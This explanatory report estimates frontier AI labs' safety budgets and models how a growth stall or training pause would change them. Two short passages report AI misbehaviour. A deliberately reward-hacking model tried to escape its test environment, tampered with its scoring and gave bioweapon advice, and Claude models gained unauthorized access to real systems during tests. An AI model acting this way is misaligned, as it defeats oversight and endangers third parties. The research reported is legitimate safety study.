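# Safety team budgets at frontier AI labs when revenue growth stops

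## What a safety budget is and who pays for it

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They sell access to these models, mostly through monthly subscriptions for individuals and usage-based fees for businesses that build the models into their own software. Some also sell other things. OpenAI, for example, sells advertising and cybersecurity products.

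Frontier AI labs do most of the technical research on making AI safe. A lab's safety budget is what it spends on salaries, stock pay and computing time to make its AI systems safe. The money comes from sales, investors or a parent company's profits. These budgets took shape during very fast growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, for example, was about twelve times that of a year earlier. It is unclear what would happen to safety budgets if growth ended, either because labs stopped training stronger models or because customers stopped spending more.

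### What safety teams do

Labs must do some safety work to sell their models. These product safeguards include misuse filters, monitoring and testing before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a typical example, automatic filters called classifiers that check what users type and what Claude writes, and block prohibited requests such as those for malware. Every generally released Claude model has these filters. Only outside security testers and some early partners use versions with weaker ones.

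Long-term alignment research aims to keep future, more capable systems doing what people intend, and has no immediate use in products. One example from the same post concerns reinforcement learning, a part of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. Some tasks have flaws that let a model collect the reward by cheating. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks to find out what it would learn. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside companies, tampered with its own scoring, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Customers will never use that model, but the researchers learned from it about how cheating in training spreads into other bad behavior.

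The boundary between the two kinds of work is blurry, and this experiment is close to it, since Anthropic also removes flawed tasks from the training of models it sells. The distinction still matters for funding, because a lab needs filters on its models for as long as it sells them, but it could end most of its long-term research and its customers would notice nothing for some time.

### What the money buys

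Salaries are the simplest part. Pay in shares is more complicated because its value to staff rises and falls with the company's valuation. If a researcher earns a hypothetical $300,000 in cash and $300,000 in shares each year, a halving of the share price cuts their pay by a quarter, even though the lab hasn't cut its safety budget. The lab must then give out more shares, pay more cash or accept that some people will leave. Valuations in turn depend on progress. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep offering better models to justify their valuations.

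Safety teams also need computing time, both for experiments like the one above and for monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company's new internal monitoring required computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Inference is the computing used to run a model, as opposed to adjusting it. Much of this monitoring covers models in training and in evaluations. A lab that trained less would have less to monitor, so a pause could shrink this part of the safety budget without anyone deciding to cut it.

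Labs usually buy computing through compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity over several years, often whether or not the lab uses it. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it for computing and infrastructure (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. Safety staff share this capacity with capabilities research, the research and training meant to make models more capable. If a pause idled the training clusters, a lab might have a good deal of computing it had already paid for, which it could lend to safety work or try to sell to customers.

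### A pause, a stall and a fall in revenue

A pause is a halt to training more capable models while existing models stay on sale. In a growth stall, revenue stops rising, whatever the cause. In a fall in revenue, customers pay the lab less than before. A long pause may well lead to a stall and then a fall in revenue, but in 2026 one lab's revenue rose during a partial pause, and another lab's revenue stalled for reasons other than a pause.

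In August 2026 Anthropic halted the riskier part of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Its revenue for the quarter that included the halt was $17 billion, as Nolan reports, up from $11.6 billion in the quarter before. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, which is still very fast. This is only weak evidence about what a real pause would do, because the halt covered part of the training and lasted weeks, and customers that quarter were paying for models Anthropic had already finished.

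OpenAI is the opposite case. Its annualized revenue, meaning the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier. (Anthropic's $17 billion quarter annualizes to $68 billion, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because OpenAI does not disclose its method.) *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the plateau to the poor reception of the company's newest model and to strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August, but its revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The pause could conceivably have slowed revenue later,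 since it would delay the next model without affecting the current one, but neither article suggests this.

A stall in revenue can leave a lab short of money even if no customer leaves. OpenAI's $50 billion was about 20% below its internal expectations, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. A lab that had hired staff and signed contracts to match such a target would be short by more than $10 billion a year, even if its sales held steady. It could close some of the gap by canceling planned growth, for instance by leaving vacancies open. After a fall in revenue, a lab has less room to do that, so it has to cut things it already pays for or find someone to cover the difference.

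### Who pauses, and what rivals do

How much a pause costs a lab depends heavily on whether its competitors pause too.

When one lab pauses alone, its rivals keep training and eventually offer something better. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, says this limited how far either Anthropic or OpenAI was willing to slow down, because customers might switch to a more capable model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would do better if everyone held back, but each does better still by continuing while the others hold back, so nobody wants to go first. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single lab would mainly change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). This argument is convenient for a company that would rather not stop,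 but it is probably right about the commercial effects, at least for pauses longer than the few weeks that labs have tried so far.

A pause agreed across the industry removes most of that danger, because no lab in the agreement can win another's customers with a stronger model. Labs outside the agreement still can, and Chinese developers are the obvious candidates. When the heads of four leading American labs endorsed slower development in September 2026, Berkowitz (2026) found no similar mood in China in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The four had not endorsed a pause in the sense used here. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

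Agreements between competitors to slow down also carry a legal risk that pausing alone does not. Within a week of those endorsements, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI, Elon Musk's lab), alleging an illegal deal to slow down that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

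The third possibility is a pause imposed by law. It binds every lab under the country's jurisdiction, including those that would never have signed an agreement, and managers don't have to explain to investors why they stopped. Its effect on revenue and on safety research depends on how the law is written. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that a government could enforce a temporary halt by requiring companies to spend all their computing on inference for outside customers. Sales would continue, and labs would have more capacity to sell than before. Taken literally, the rule would also leave no computing for alignment experiments. Lifland and colleagues regard it as a stopgap, and their next proposal would lower the share reserved for customers to about 70% and set aside perhaps 25% for safety work that companies must publish.

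### Labs that live on sales and labs with a parent

A product-funded lab gets its money from its own sales and from outside investors, while a parent-funded lab is part of a larger company whose other businesses can pay for it. This difference shows in how labs obtain computing power, their largest need. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas the labs at Google and Meta use chips that their parent companies mostly own and also use for other purposes.

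| Lab | Type | Who pays | Main source of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Product-funded | Customers; shareholders, including the public since November 2026 | Rented from cloud companies |
| OpenAI | Product-funded | Customers; private investors | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | Parent-funded | Alphabet, Google's parent company | A share of Google's chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Parent-funded | Meta | A share of Meta's chips, plus some rented capacity |
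| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Parent-funded | SpaceX | Its own data centers in Memphis |

Of the two product-funded labs, OpenAI depends far more on investors. Anthropic came close to covering its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, with a loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, and Forlini notes that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its asking valuation. Investor confidence therefore affects OpenAI's safety budget more directly than Anthropic's, at least while Anthropic's sales hold up.

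A lab funded by a parent company has to compete for resources with the parent's other businesses, some of which earn the profits that pay for the lab. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google's cloud business takes about half of the company's supply, and DeepMind probably uses a little under half. These shares overlap because the cloud business also runs DeepMind's models for customers. At Meta, the systems that choose posts and advertisements need chips too.

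xAI is the least comfortable fit in the table. It belongs to SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, so a parent can carry it. But it also earns money from a competitor: Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent one of its Memphis data centers and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. If Anthropic ran short of money, its rival would feel it.

Cloud companies complicate the sorting further because several hold large stakes in labs they do not own. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Such a partner can be the lab's cloud provider, its shareholder and, in Google's case, its competitor. It has reasons to help the lab through a bad year, for example by delaying bills or buying more shares, since it would otherwise lose both an investment and a major customer. However, it has no duty to help and may have little say over how the lab spends the money.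 Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes a class of shares without voting rights whose holders are primarily "strategic business partners". Alphabet can decide what DeepMind spends on safety, but holding such shares would not give it a vote on Anthropic's safety spending.

Anthropic's legal form also affects who decides. The company is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore defend safety spending that lowers profits, though their duty to balance these interests does not set an amount.

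### Keep, cut or expand

When growth stops, a lab can keep its safety budget, cut it or expand it. Keeping it means keeping roughly the same people and the same computing time, which may take more cash than before if the company's shares have lost value. A lab can cut the budget by laying people off, leaving vacancies unfilled or giving the same team less computing time. It can expand the budget without hiring by moving people from other work. Anthropic did something like this in the spring of 2026, when it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. A lab could also expand one part of the budget while cutting another, for example by adding staff to the safeguards its products need while letting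 long-term alignment research shrink.

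## How much frontier labs spend on safety now

No frontier lab appears to publish its safety budget in dollars. The dollar figures that labs do publish are usually for outside work. For example, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research and has a $2 million program for outside studies of AI and mental health, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *Index* is a twice-yearly report in which independent experts grade AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI risks as one of the main areas, but this money is separate from the lab's own safety budget.

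The evidence on safety spending inside the labs is indirect and consists of one company's figure for computing time, a few estimates of staff numbers, and counts of published research.

### Computing time

The closest figure to a safety budget comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20 went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That is well below the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI promised to long-term alignment research in 2023, although the two percentages are shares of different totals.

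Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it left out work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the separate pool of computing that runs its safety filters. The company also says that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so safety's share of computing doesn't directly show how much effort goes into it. This is plausible, since a researcher can spend a month reading transcripts and designing a test that takes a few hours to run, while a month of frontier training uses thousands of chips throughout. But Anthropic chose what to count, and when it published the figure it was still planning to let outside evaluators check such numbers. The estimate also covers only one week, and a large training run in that week would have pushed safety's share below its usual level.

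News reports disagree about what another number in the post, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-led research, meaning research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-led research's share of all research computing, which would make it unrelated to safety. Because of this disagreement, the 6% figure is safer to use.

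Even a perfectly measured share would be a poor guide to what happens in a pause, because safety's share can rise without any additional safety work. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research computing, six of them for safety, and then halts 60 units of capabilities work. Safety's share rises from 6% to 15% (6 out of 40). Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if labs coordinate a slowdown. Determining whether a paused lab has expanded its safety work would require the amount of computing as well as the percentage.

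Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is probably right about the total, since an inspector can count chips, but it is much harder to find out what each chip was used for.

### Final training runs and everything else

For other labs, the best available breakdown separates spending on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, from spending on other research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare the two for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies disclosed their research computing costs when they went public in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

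They then worked out what the final runs of the Chinese models would have cost:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes about 1.1 million chip-hours if the chips achieve 25% of that speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu did not know the true efficiency or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

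| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without the Hailuo family of models, whose cost is hard to estimate because the company released too little information. Still, in all three cases most of the money went to work other than final runs, such as small-scale experiments, generating training data, and training models that the company never released.

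Any safety experiments that OpenAI charged to research in 2024 are included in the other $4.5 billion or so. Outsiders can't identify them, because safety and capabilities experiments often involve the same operations, such as training a small model, changing something and training it again. The experiments differ in purpose, which cloud bills don't show.

The split also affects what a pause would do. A rule that stopped only final training runs would have left about 90% of OpenAI's research computing untouched in 2024, including safety experiments. A broader halt on training experiments could also stop alignment research that involves training models, unless the rule exempted it. The figures are two years old, though, and OpenAI's mix of work has probably changed since.

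### Staff counts

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, puts her total at about 373 full-time people out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI had roughly 200 and xAI two or three. If those figures are part of the 373, Anthropic and DeepMind had about 170 between them.

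These numbers may be unreliable. According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose her counting method or define "safety role". The term could cover quite different jobs, including alignment researchers, security testers, content moderators and policy staff. The figure for xAI is the easiest to believe, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there in the summer of 2026.

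Asking the labs directly has revealed little about their safety spending. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), companies could state the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each of their safety teams. Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), dangerous-capability testing and safeguards, and said it had others, but gave no staff numbers for any of them.

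*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 full-time technical safety workers across the whole field in 2025, including independent research groups. An earlier model had predicted 484. Olson's 373 is more than 60% of the 604, which is surprisingly high for four companies. Hiring between the two counts may explain some of this, and Olson may have included jobs outside technical research. Outsiders can also estimate team sizes from published research, but this misses teams that publish little, and safeguards teams have good reason not to publish the details of their defenses.

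Headcounts are less reliable when employees split their time between safety and other work. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to count each person once, under their main team. Under that rule, 1,000 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety would add nothing to the total, although together they do as much safety work as 100 full-time staff. Temporary transfers can also distort headcounts. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers, nearly as many people as Olson's estimate of all safety staff at Anthropic and DeepMind combined.

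The total workforce also changes quickly. Days after Olson's column, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff within the year. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share of the workforce would fall by almost half.

AI systems now do part of the work. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. Anthropic relies even more on automation to oversee its own AI agents. Automated systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity for a closer look each week, and people review only the 50 or so most urgent. Cutting the computing power for these systems could weaken safety work a great deal even if staff numbers stayed the same.

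### Publication counts

Published research is easier to count than staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, published by Lennart Finke in January 2026, covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke had one of Google's Gemini models estimate from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how each lab's share of safety publications changed over time.

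Because of the rounding, a title with a 55% chance of being about safety counts as a full safety publication, while one with a 45% chance doesn't count at all. The model's input was also limited to titles, so it could have missed a long safety chapter in a paper announcing a new product.

OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, while Anthropic's showed what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend". He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while its product teams began to publish more.

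In a later version of the post, Finke says his method accurately measures something with a dubious connection to what he wants to know. The analysis gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. It also compares front-page announcements at two labs with a full index of papers at the third. The labs' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so any ranking of the three is uncertain.

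One reader also pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. If, say, 43 of the 86 posts in his sample were about safety, adding 30 safety posts from the alignment blog would raise the share from 50% to 63%. Finke agreed and said he would probably need to make a second version.

Another reader objected that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, which is the work safety research should be compared with. This secrecy makes every lab look more devoted to safety than it is. Finke replied that he expected successful results to be published within about six months. The reader disagreed, and commercial incentives support the reader's view. A lab gains little by giving away a training method that its rivals lack, whereas publishing safety research does it less commercial harm and helps its reputation.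 DeepMind's figure also has an error in the other direction, because the lab publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its chatbots, and each of those papers lowers safety's share.

Publication counts are more useful for showing which safety topics a lab neglects. An earlier study sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It also considered how much each company stood to gain from each approach, through its reputation, through lighter regulation or through more useful products. In three areas the study found few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

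- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study how this happens
- multi-agent safety, which concerns risks that arise when many AI systems interact
- safety by design, which means building systems that are safe because of how they are constructed

This work would be an obvious target for cuts, since a lab could stop it without losing sales. But the forecast has proved wrong in at least one case, since Anthropic created a model organism of misalignment by training a model on 80 flawed tasks. Labs may also have a stronger business reason to study multi-agent safety now that they run so many agents. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026.

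### What counts as safety work

Much of the disagreement between these measures comes from how they define safety work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. This teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more pleasant and useful, which helps sell it. The Future of Life Institute's survey lists the technique as product safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would probably classify it as capabilities research, because its proposal for audited disclosures of computing puts any work that makes models more capable at all in that category, even if the work also makes them safer.

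Dean and Larsen use a strict rule because they want to verify a slowdown, and a lab could evade a looser rule by relabeling capabilities research as safety. An estimate of how much safety research would continue through a bad year needs to include mixed work, much of which labs would probably keep because it improves the product. Anthropic's 6% is based on a strict rule much like Dean and Larsen's, so it is of little use for estimating mixed work.

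Safety's reported share also depends on the total used. Dean and Larsen imagine a lab in which research with no benefit for capabilities takes 4% of all computing, safety filters take another 4%, and capabilities research takes 64%. If all of that first 4% is safety research, the lab could truthfully report safety's share as 4% of all computing, 6% of research computing, or 8% of all computing with the filters included.

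### OpenAI by two measures

OpenAI appears to spend generously on safety if measured by headcount. Olson estimates that it had about 200 safety staff in March 2026, more than the other three labs combined. Finke found that the share of OpenAI's publications devoted to safety was growing.

The company looks much less generous when the cost of those people is compared with its sales. If each of the 200 earns $600,000 a year in cash and shares, as in the earlier example, the total would be $120 million, or about 0.24% of the company's $50 billion in annualized revenue. Even at $2 million each, it would be less than 1%.

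Labs probably spend more on computing for safety work than on pay for safety staff. Anthropic gave safety 6% of its research computing in July 2026. The same share of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 would have cost $300 million. There is no evidence that OpenAI gave safety that share, and its computing bill has grown a great deal since then, but the figure shows how much spending an estimate based on headcount can miss.

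Dismissing all 200 people would save about $120 million a year at the lower pay figure. That is roughly 1% of the gap of more than $10 billion between OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026 and its internal target. A lab in that position would have to find nearly all its savings elsewhere, but it might still cut the safety team.

### A defensible range

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably spend between 3% and 15% of their research and development budgets on safety, counting product safeguards in both the safety budget and the total. xAI's share is probably close to zero.

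The low end is based on Olson's 3.4%. That is probably too low as a share of research staff, because her total of 11,000 appears to include all the labs' employees, even those in sales and administration. If half of them did technical work, safety staff would make up nearly 7% of that half, close to Anthropic's 6% for computing.

The high end is more of a guess. It combines Anthropic's 6%, a similar amount for filters, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and a few percentage points for mixed work. A lab with internal monitoring as heavy as OpenAI's could go higher. DeepMind's place in the range is especially uncertain because the share of its computing that goes to safety isn't public. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates its safety staff from the lab's research agenda and publications, not from company figures.

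Better data would narrow the range of estimates but not eliminate it, because the estimates also depend on what counts as safety work. An auditor with full access to a lab's accounts could find out how many people work on its filters and how many chips the filters use, but would still have to decide whether to count training a chatbot to be polite and to refuse bomb-making requests.

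## Economic models of why a lab pays for safety

A profit-seeking lab should spend on safety as long as each extra dollar returns more than a dollar. The return can come from customers, avoiding lawsuits and regulation, easier hiring, or releasing the next AI model sooner. Owners may also value safety for its own sake. When revenue growth pauses or stalls, some of these motives weaken and others can strengthen, so the effect on the safety budget depends on which motives justified the spending before.

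### Five motives

Customers pay more for an AI model they can rely on. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a lab that sells access to its model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the lab's. The lab still has a reason to prevent such errors, because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer product. But the agencies keep part of the benefit, so the lab may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. The analysis covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes, and it fits product safeguards much better than long-term alignment research.

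Accidents can bring lawsuits and new regulation, which gives labs a financial reason to prevent them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company that pays for only part of the harm if its AI causes a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more general point that many potential harms fall on third parties, so a product costs its developer less than it costs society. A lab that expects to pay a tenth of the damage has roughly a tenth of the financial reason to prevent it. Because no company can pay out more than it owns, this incentive is weakest, relative to the damage, for the largest disasters.

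A reputation for safety can also help a lab hire. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts the leading labs' 80 safety papers by approach. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies with better safety reputations to attract better staff as well as more customers, but they did not measure the effect. It is probably larger for alignment research than for safeguards, since people who worry about future AI systems want to work on alignment.

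Safety work may be a condition for releasing the next AI model. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a certain capability threshold only once it had the required safeguards in place. When it revised the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the rule had pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers for blocking content related to chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost to the business. This is the company's own assessment, but it did put the classifiers into use in May 2025. The classifiers are product safeguards, and there is less evidence that release rules have led labs to fund long-term alignment research.

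Finally, the owners may care about the outcome. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI each began with reducing large-scale AI risks as an important aim. Their analysis nevertheless leaves out values, partly because companies may become more profit-driven as the financial stakes rise.

### A simple spending model

Suppose a lab decides each year how much to spend on one kind of safety work. Call this amount S, in millions of dollars. Five numbers, also in millions of dollars, measure the strength of each motive for that kind of work: C for customers, L for lawsuits and regulation, T for talent, R for release and O for owners. The next dollar of spending then brings back this many dollars:

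(C + L + T + R + O) ÷ S

Dividing by S makes returns diminish. If the lab doubles its spending, the next dollar brings back half as much. (In terms of calculus, the total benefit from customers is C × ln S, and likewise for the other motives.) The lab should keep spending until the next dollar brings back exactly one dollar, which happens when

S = C + L + T + R + O

Each of the five numbers is therefore the amount of spending its motive justifies. O differs from the others because it is profit the owners are willing to give up for safety, not money the lab receives.

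R = v × k, where v is the extra profit the lab expects if it releases its next AI model this year, and k is the number of percentage points that 1% more safety spending adds to the chance of that release.

The numbers in this example are invented. The next AI model would bring the lab $5 billion in extra profit, so v is 5,000. Product safeguards have a k of 0.03, which makes R 150, and alignment research has a k of 0.02, which makes R 100.

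| Motive (invented figures, $ millions a year) | Product safeguards | Long-term alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| C: customers | 300 | 15 |
| L: lawsuits and regulation | 120 | 15 |
| T: talent | 10 | 60 |
| R: release | 150 | 100 |
| O: owners | 20 | 60 |
| S: best amount to spend | 600 | 250 |

When the lab spends $600 million on product safeguards, the next dollar returns $1: 50 cents through customers, 20 cents through avoided lawsuits and regulation, 25 cents through release, and 5 cents through talent and owners combined. If the lab were spending $400 million, the next dollar would return $1.50, so the lab would gain by spending more.

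No lab knows these numbers precisely, and many would struggle to estimate them at all. The example can show whether a change raises or lowers the budget, but not by how much.

### When growth stops

When growth stalls, investors are harder to persuade and money is short, so the lab might approve only spending that returns at least $1.25 for each dollar. If its motives stay the same, the best amount to spend is the old amount divided by 1.25, which is $480 million for product safeguards and $200 million for alignment research.

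Both budgets fall by a fifth here only because the example leaves out how long each kind of spending takes to pay off. Filters protect this year's sales. Suppose alignment research takes three years to pay off, and the lab wants a 25% return for each year it waits. Each dollar spent on alignment must then bring back about $1.95 (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25), and the alignment budget falls to $128 million, roughly half of what it was. A stall is therefore likely to cut alignment research more than safeguards, even if nobody at the lab thinks alignment has become less important.

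### When rivals stop too

A training pause changes the lab's motives for spending on safety. Suppose the lab stops training while its rivals continue, has no plan for restarting, and eventually loses a third of its sales to them. The required return goes back to one dollar here, to isolate the effect of the pause. The release motive disappears because there is no next AI model to release, and the customer and lawsuit motives shrink along with sales. Spending on product safeguards falls from $600 million to $310 million, and spending on alignment research falls from $250 million to $140 million.

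If its rivals stop as well, the lab keeps its customers. Product safeguards then get $450 million, but alignment research gets $150 million, barely more than if the lab paused alone, because little of that funding depended on sales. Hiring might also change, because labs that aren't training have less reason to bid for capabilities researchers. Whether they still compete for safety researchers depends on what they need them for.

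A pause also changes what safety work costs. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. The answer depends on how much service customers would lose in each case. By Gan's reading of one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to things other than serving paying customers. At that level, customers would lose less if the computing came from capabilities research, even if they could use everything that research would release once development was complete. Gan's calculation is for a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe, not for a lab that wants profit. But a paused lab that couldn't sell its idle capacity would face a similar choice, and alignment experiments would cost it little beyond salaries and electricity.

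### How the pause ends

The pause considered so far has no foreseeable end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes something similar, a short pause in the United States followed by a long international moratorium, and leaves most questions about what to do during the moratorium for later. A lab under such a moratorium has no release to work toward. However, the proposal raises the possibility that governments could let a single, closely monitored project continue. A lab that hoped to run that project would have a reason to keep investing in its safety record.

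Suppose the lab may restart training once its alignment research succeeds, for example by convincing an outside examiner that it can control the next AI model. Alignment research then has far more influence on the release date. If k rises from 0.02 to 0.2, R rises from 100 to 1,000, and the best amount to spend on alignment research rises to $1,150 million, more than four times the level before the pause. Spending that much instead of $250 million would raise the chance of restarting within the year by about 31 percentage points.

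| Invented example, $ millions a year | Product safeguards | Long-term alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 600 | 250 |
| Growth stall, each dollar must return $1.25 | 480 | 200 |
| Open-ended pause by one lab | 310 | 140 |
| Open-ended pause by all labs | 450 | 150 |
| All labs pause, each restarts when its own alignment work succeeds | 450 | 1,150 |
| All labs pause, all restart when their joint alignment work succeeds | 450 | 483 |

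Even if money were short, the lab's alignment budget would fall below the original $250 million only if the lab demanded more than $4.60 in return for each dollar spent. But if researchers thought success so unlikely that k was below 0.02, the lab would spend less on alignment than it did before the pause, regardless of the rules. Anthropic faced a version of this problem with its policy. In the February 2026 revision, it wrote that some of the protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and it replaced them with goals it considered achievable.

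The last row of the table shows a different weakness. If three identical labs restart together, and the chance of success depends on their combined spending, a 1% increase by one lab raises the total by only a third of 1%. R falls to 333, and each lab spends $483 million. Spending still increases, but it would not if restarting together were worth less than $1.5 billion to each lab, which is possible because none of them would gain a lead. Choi and colleagues find a similar temptation in product releases, where a company may hold back its own AI to learn from a rival's release whether the technology is safe, particularly when both products are likely to share the same flaws and testing before release is imprecise. Clearing labs to restart one by one would avoid much of this free-riding, but the first lab to restart would gain a lead, which could bring back the race the pause was meant to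 stop.

If a pause has a set end date, safety work can't change when training resumes. The lab will still need to get its next AI model through the usual tests before release, so it keeps some reason to fund safety work, but it has no reason to spend more than before. The 2023 open letter that Choi and colleagues cite asked labs to pause for at least six months and to develop shared safety protocols in the meantime. Its stated minimum was a length of time rather than a safety result. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines two promises that a regulator might make, a limit on risk and a deadline for development. A lab can meet a limit on risk sooner by doing more safety research, but that research doesn't change when a deadline arrives.

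The outcome also depends on how someone judges whether safety work has succeeded. Under the release motive, a lab benefits from anything that ends the pause, whether that is a good test result, a weak test or successful lobbying. Anthropic found its own capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower and more expensive studies did not settle the question. An examiner deciding whether to end a pause would face the same difficulty with billions of dollars at stake.

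### Racing to the precipice

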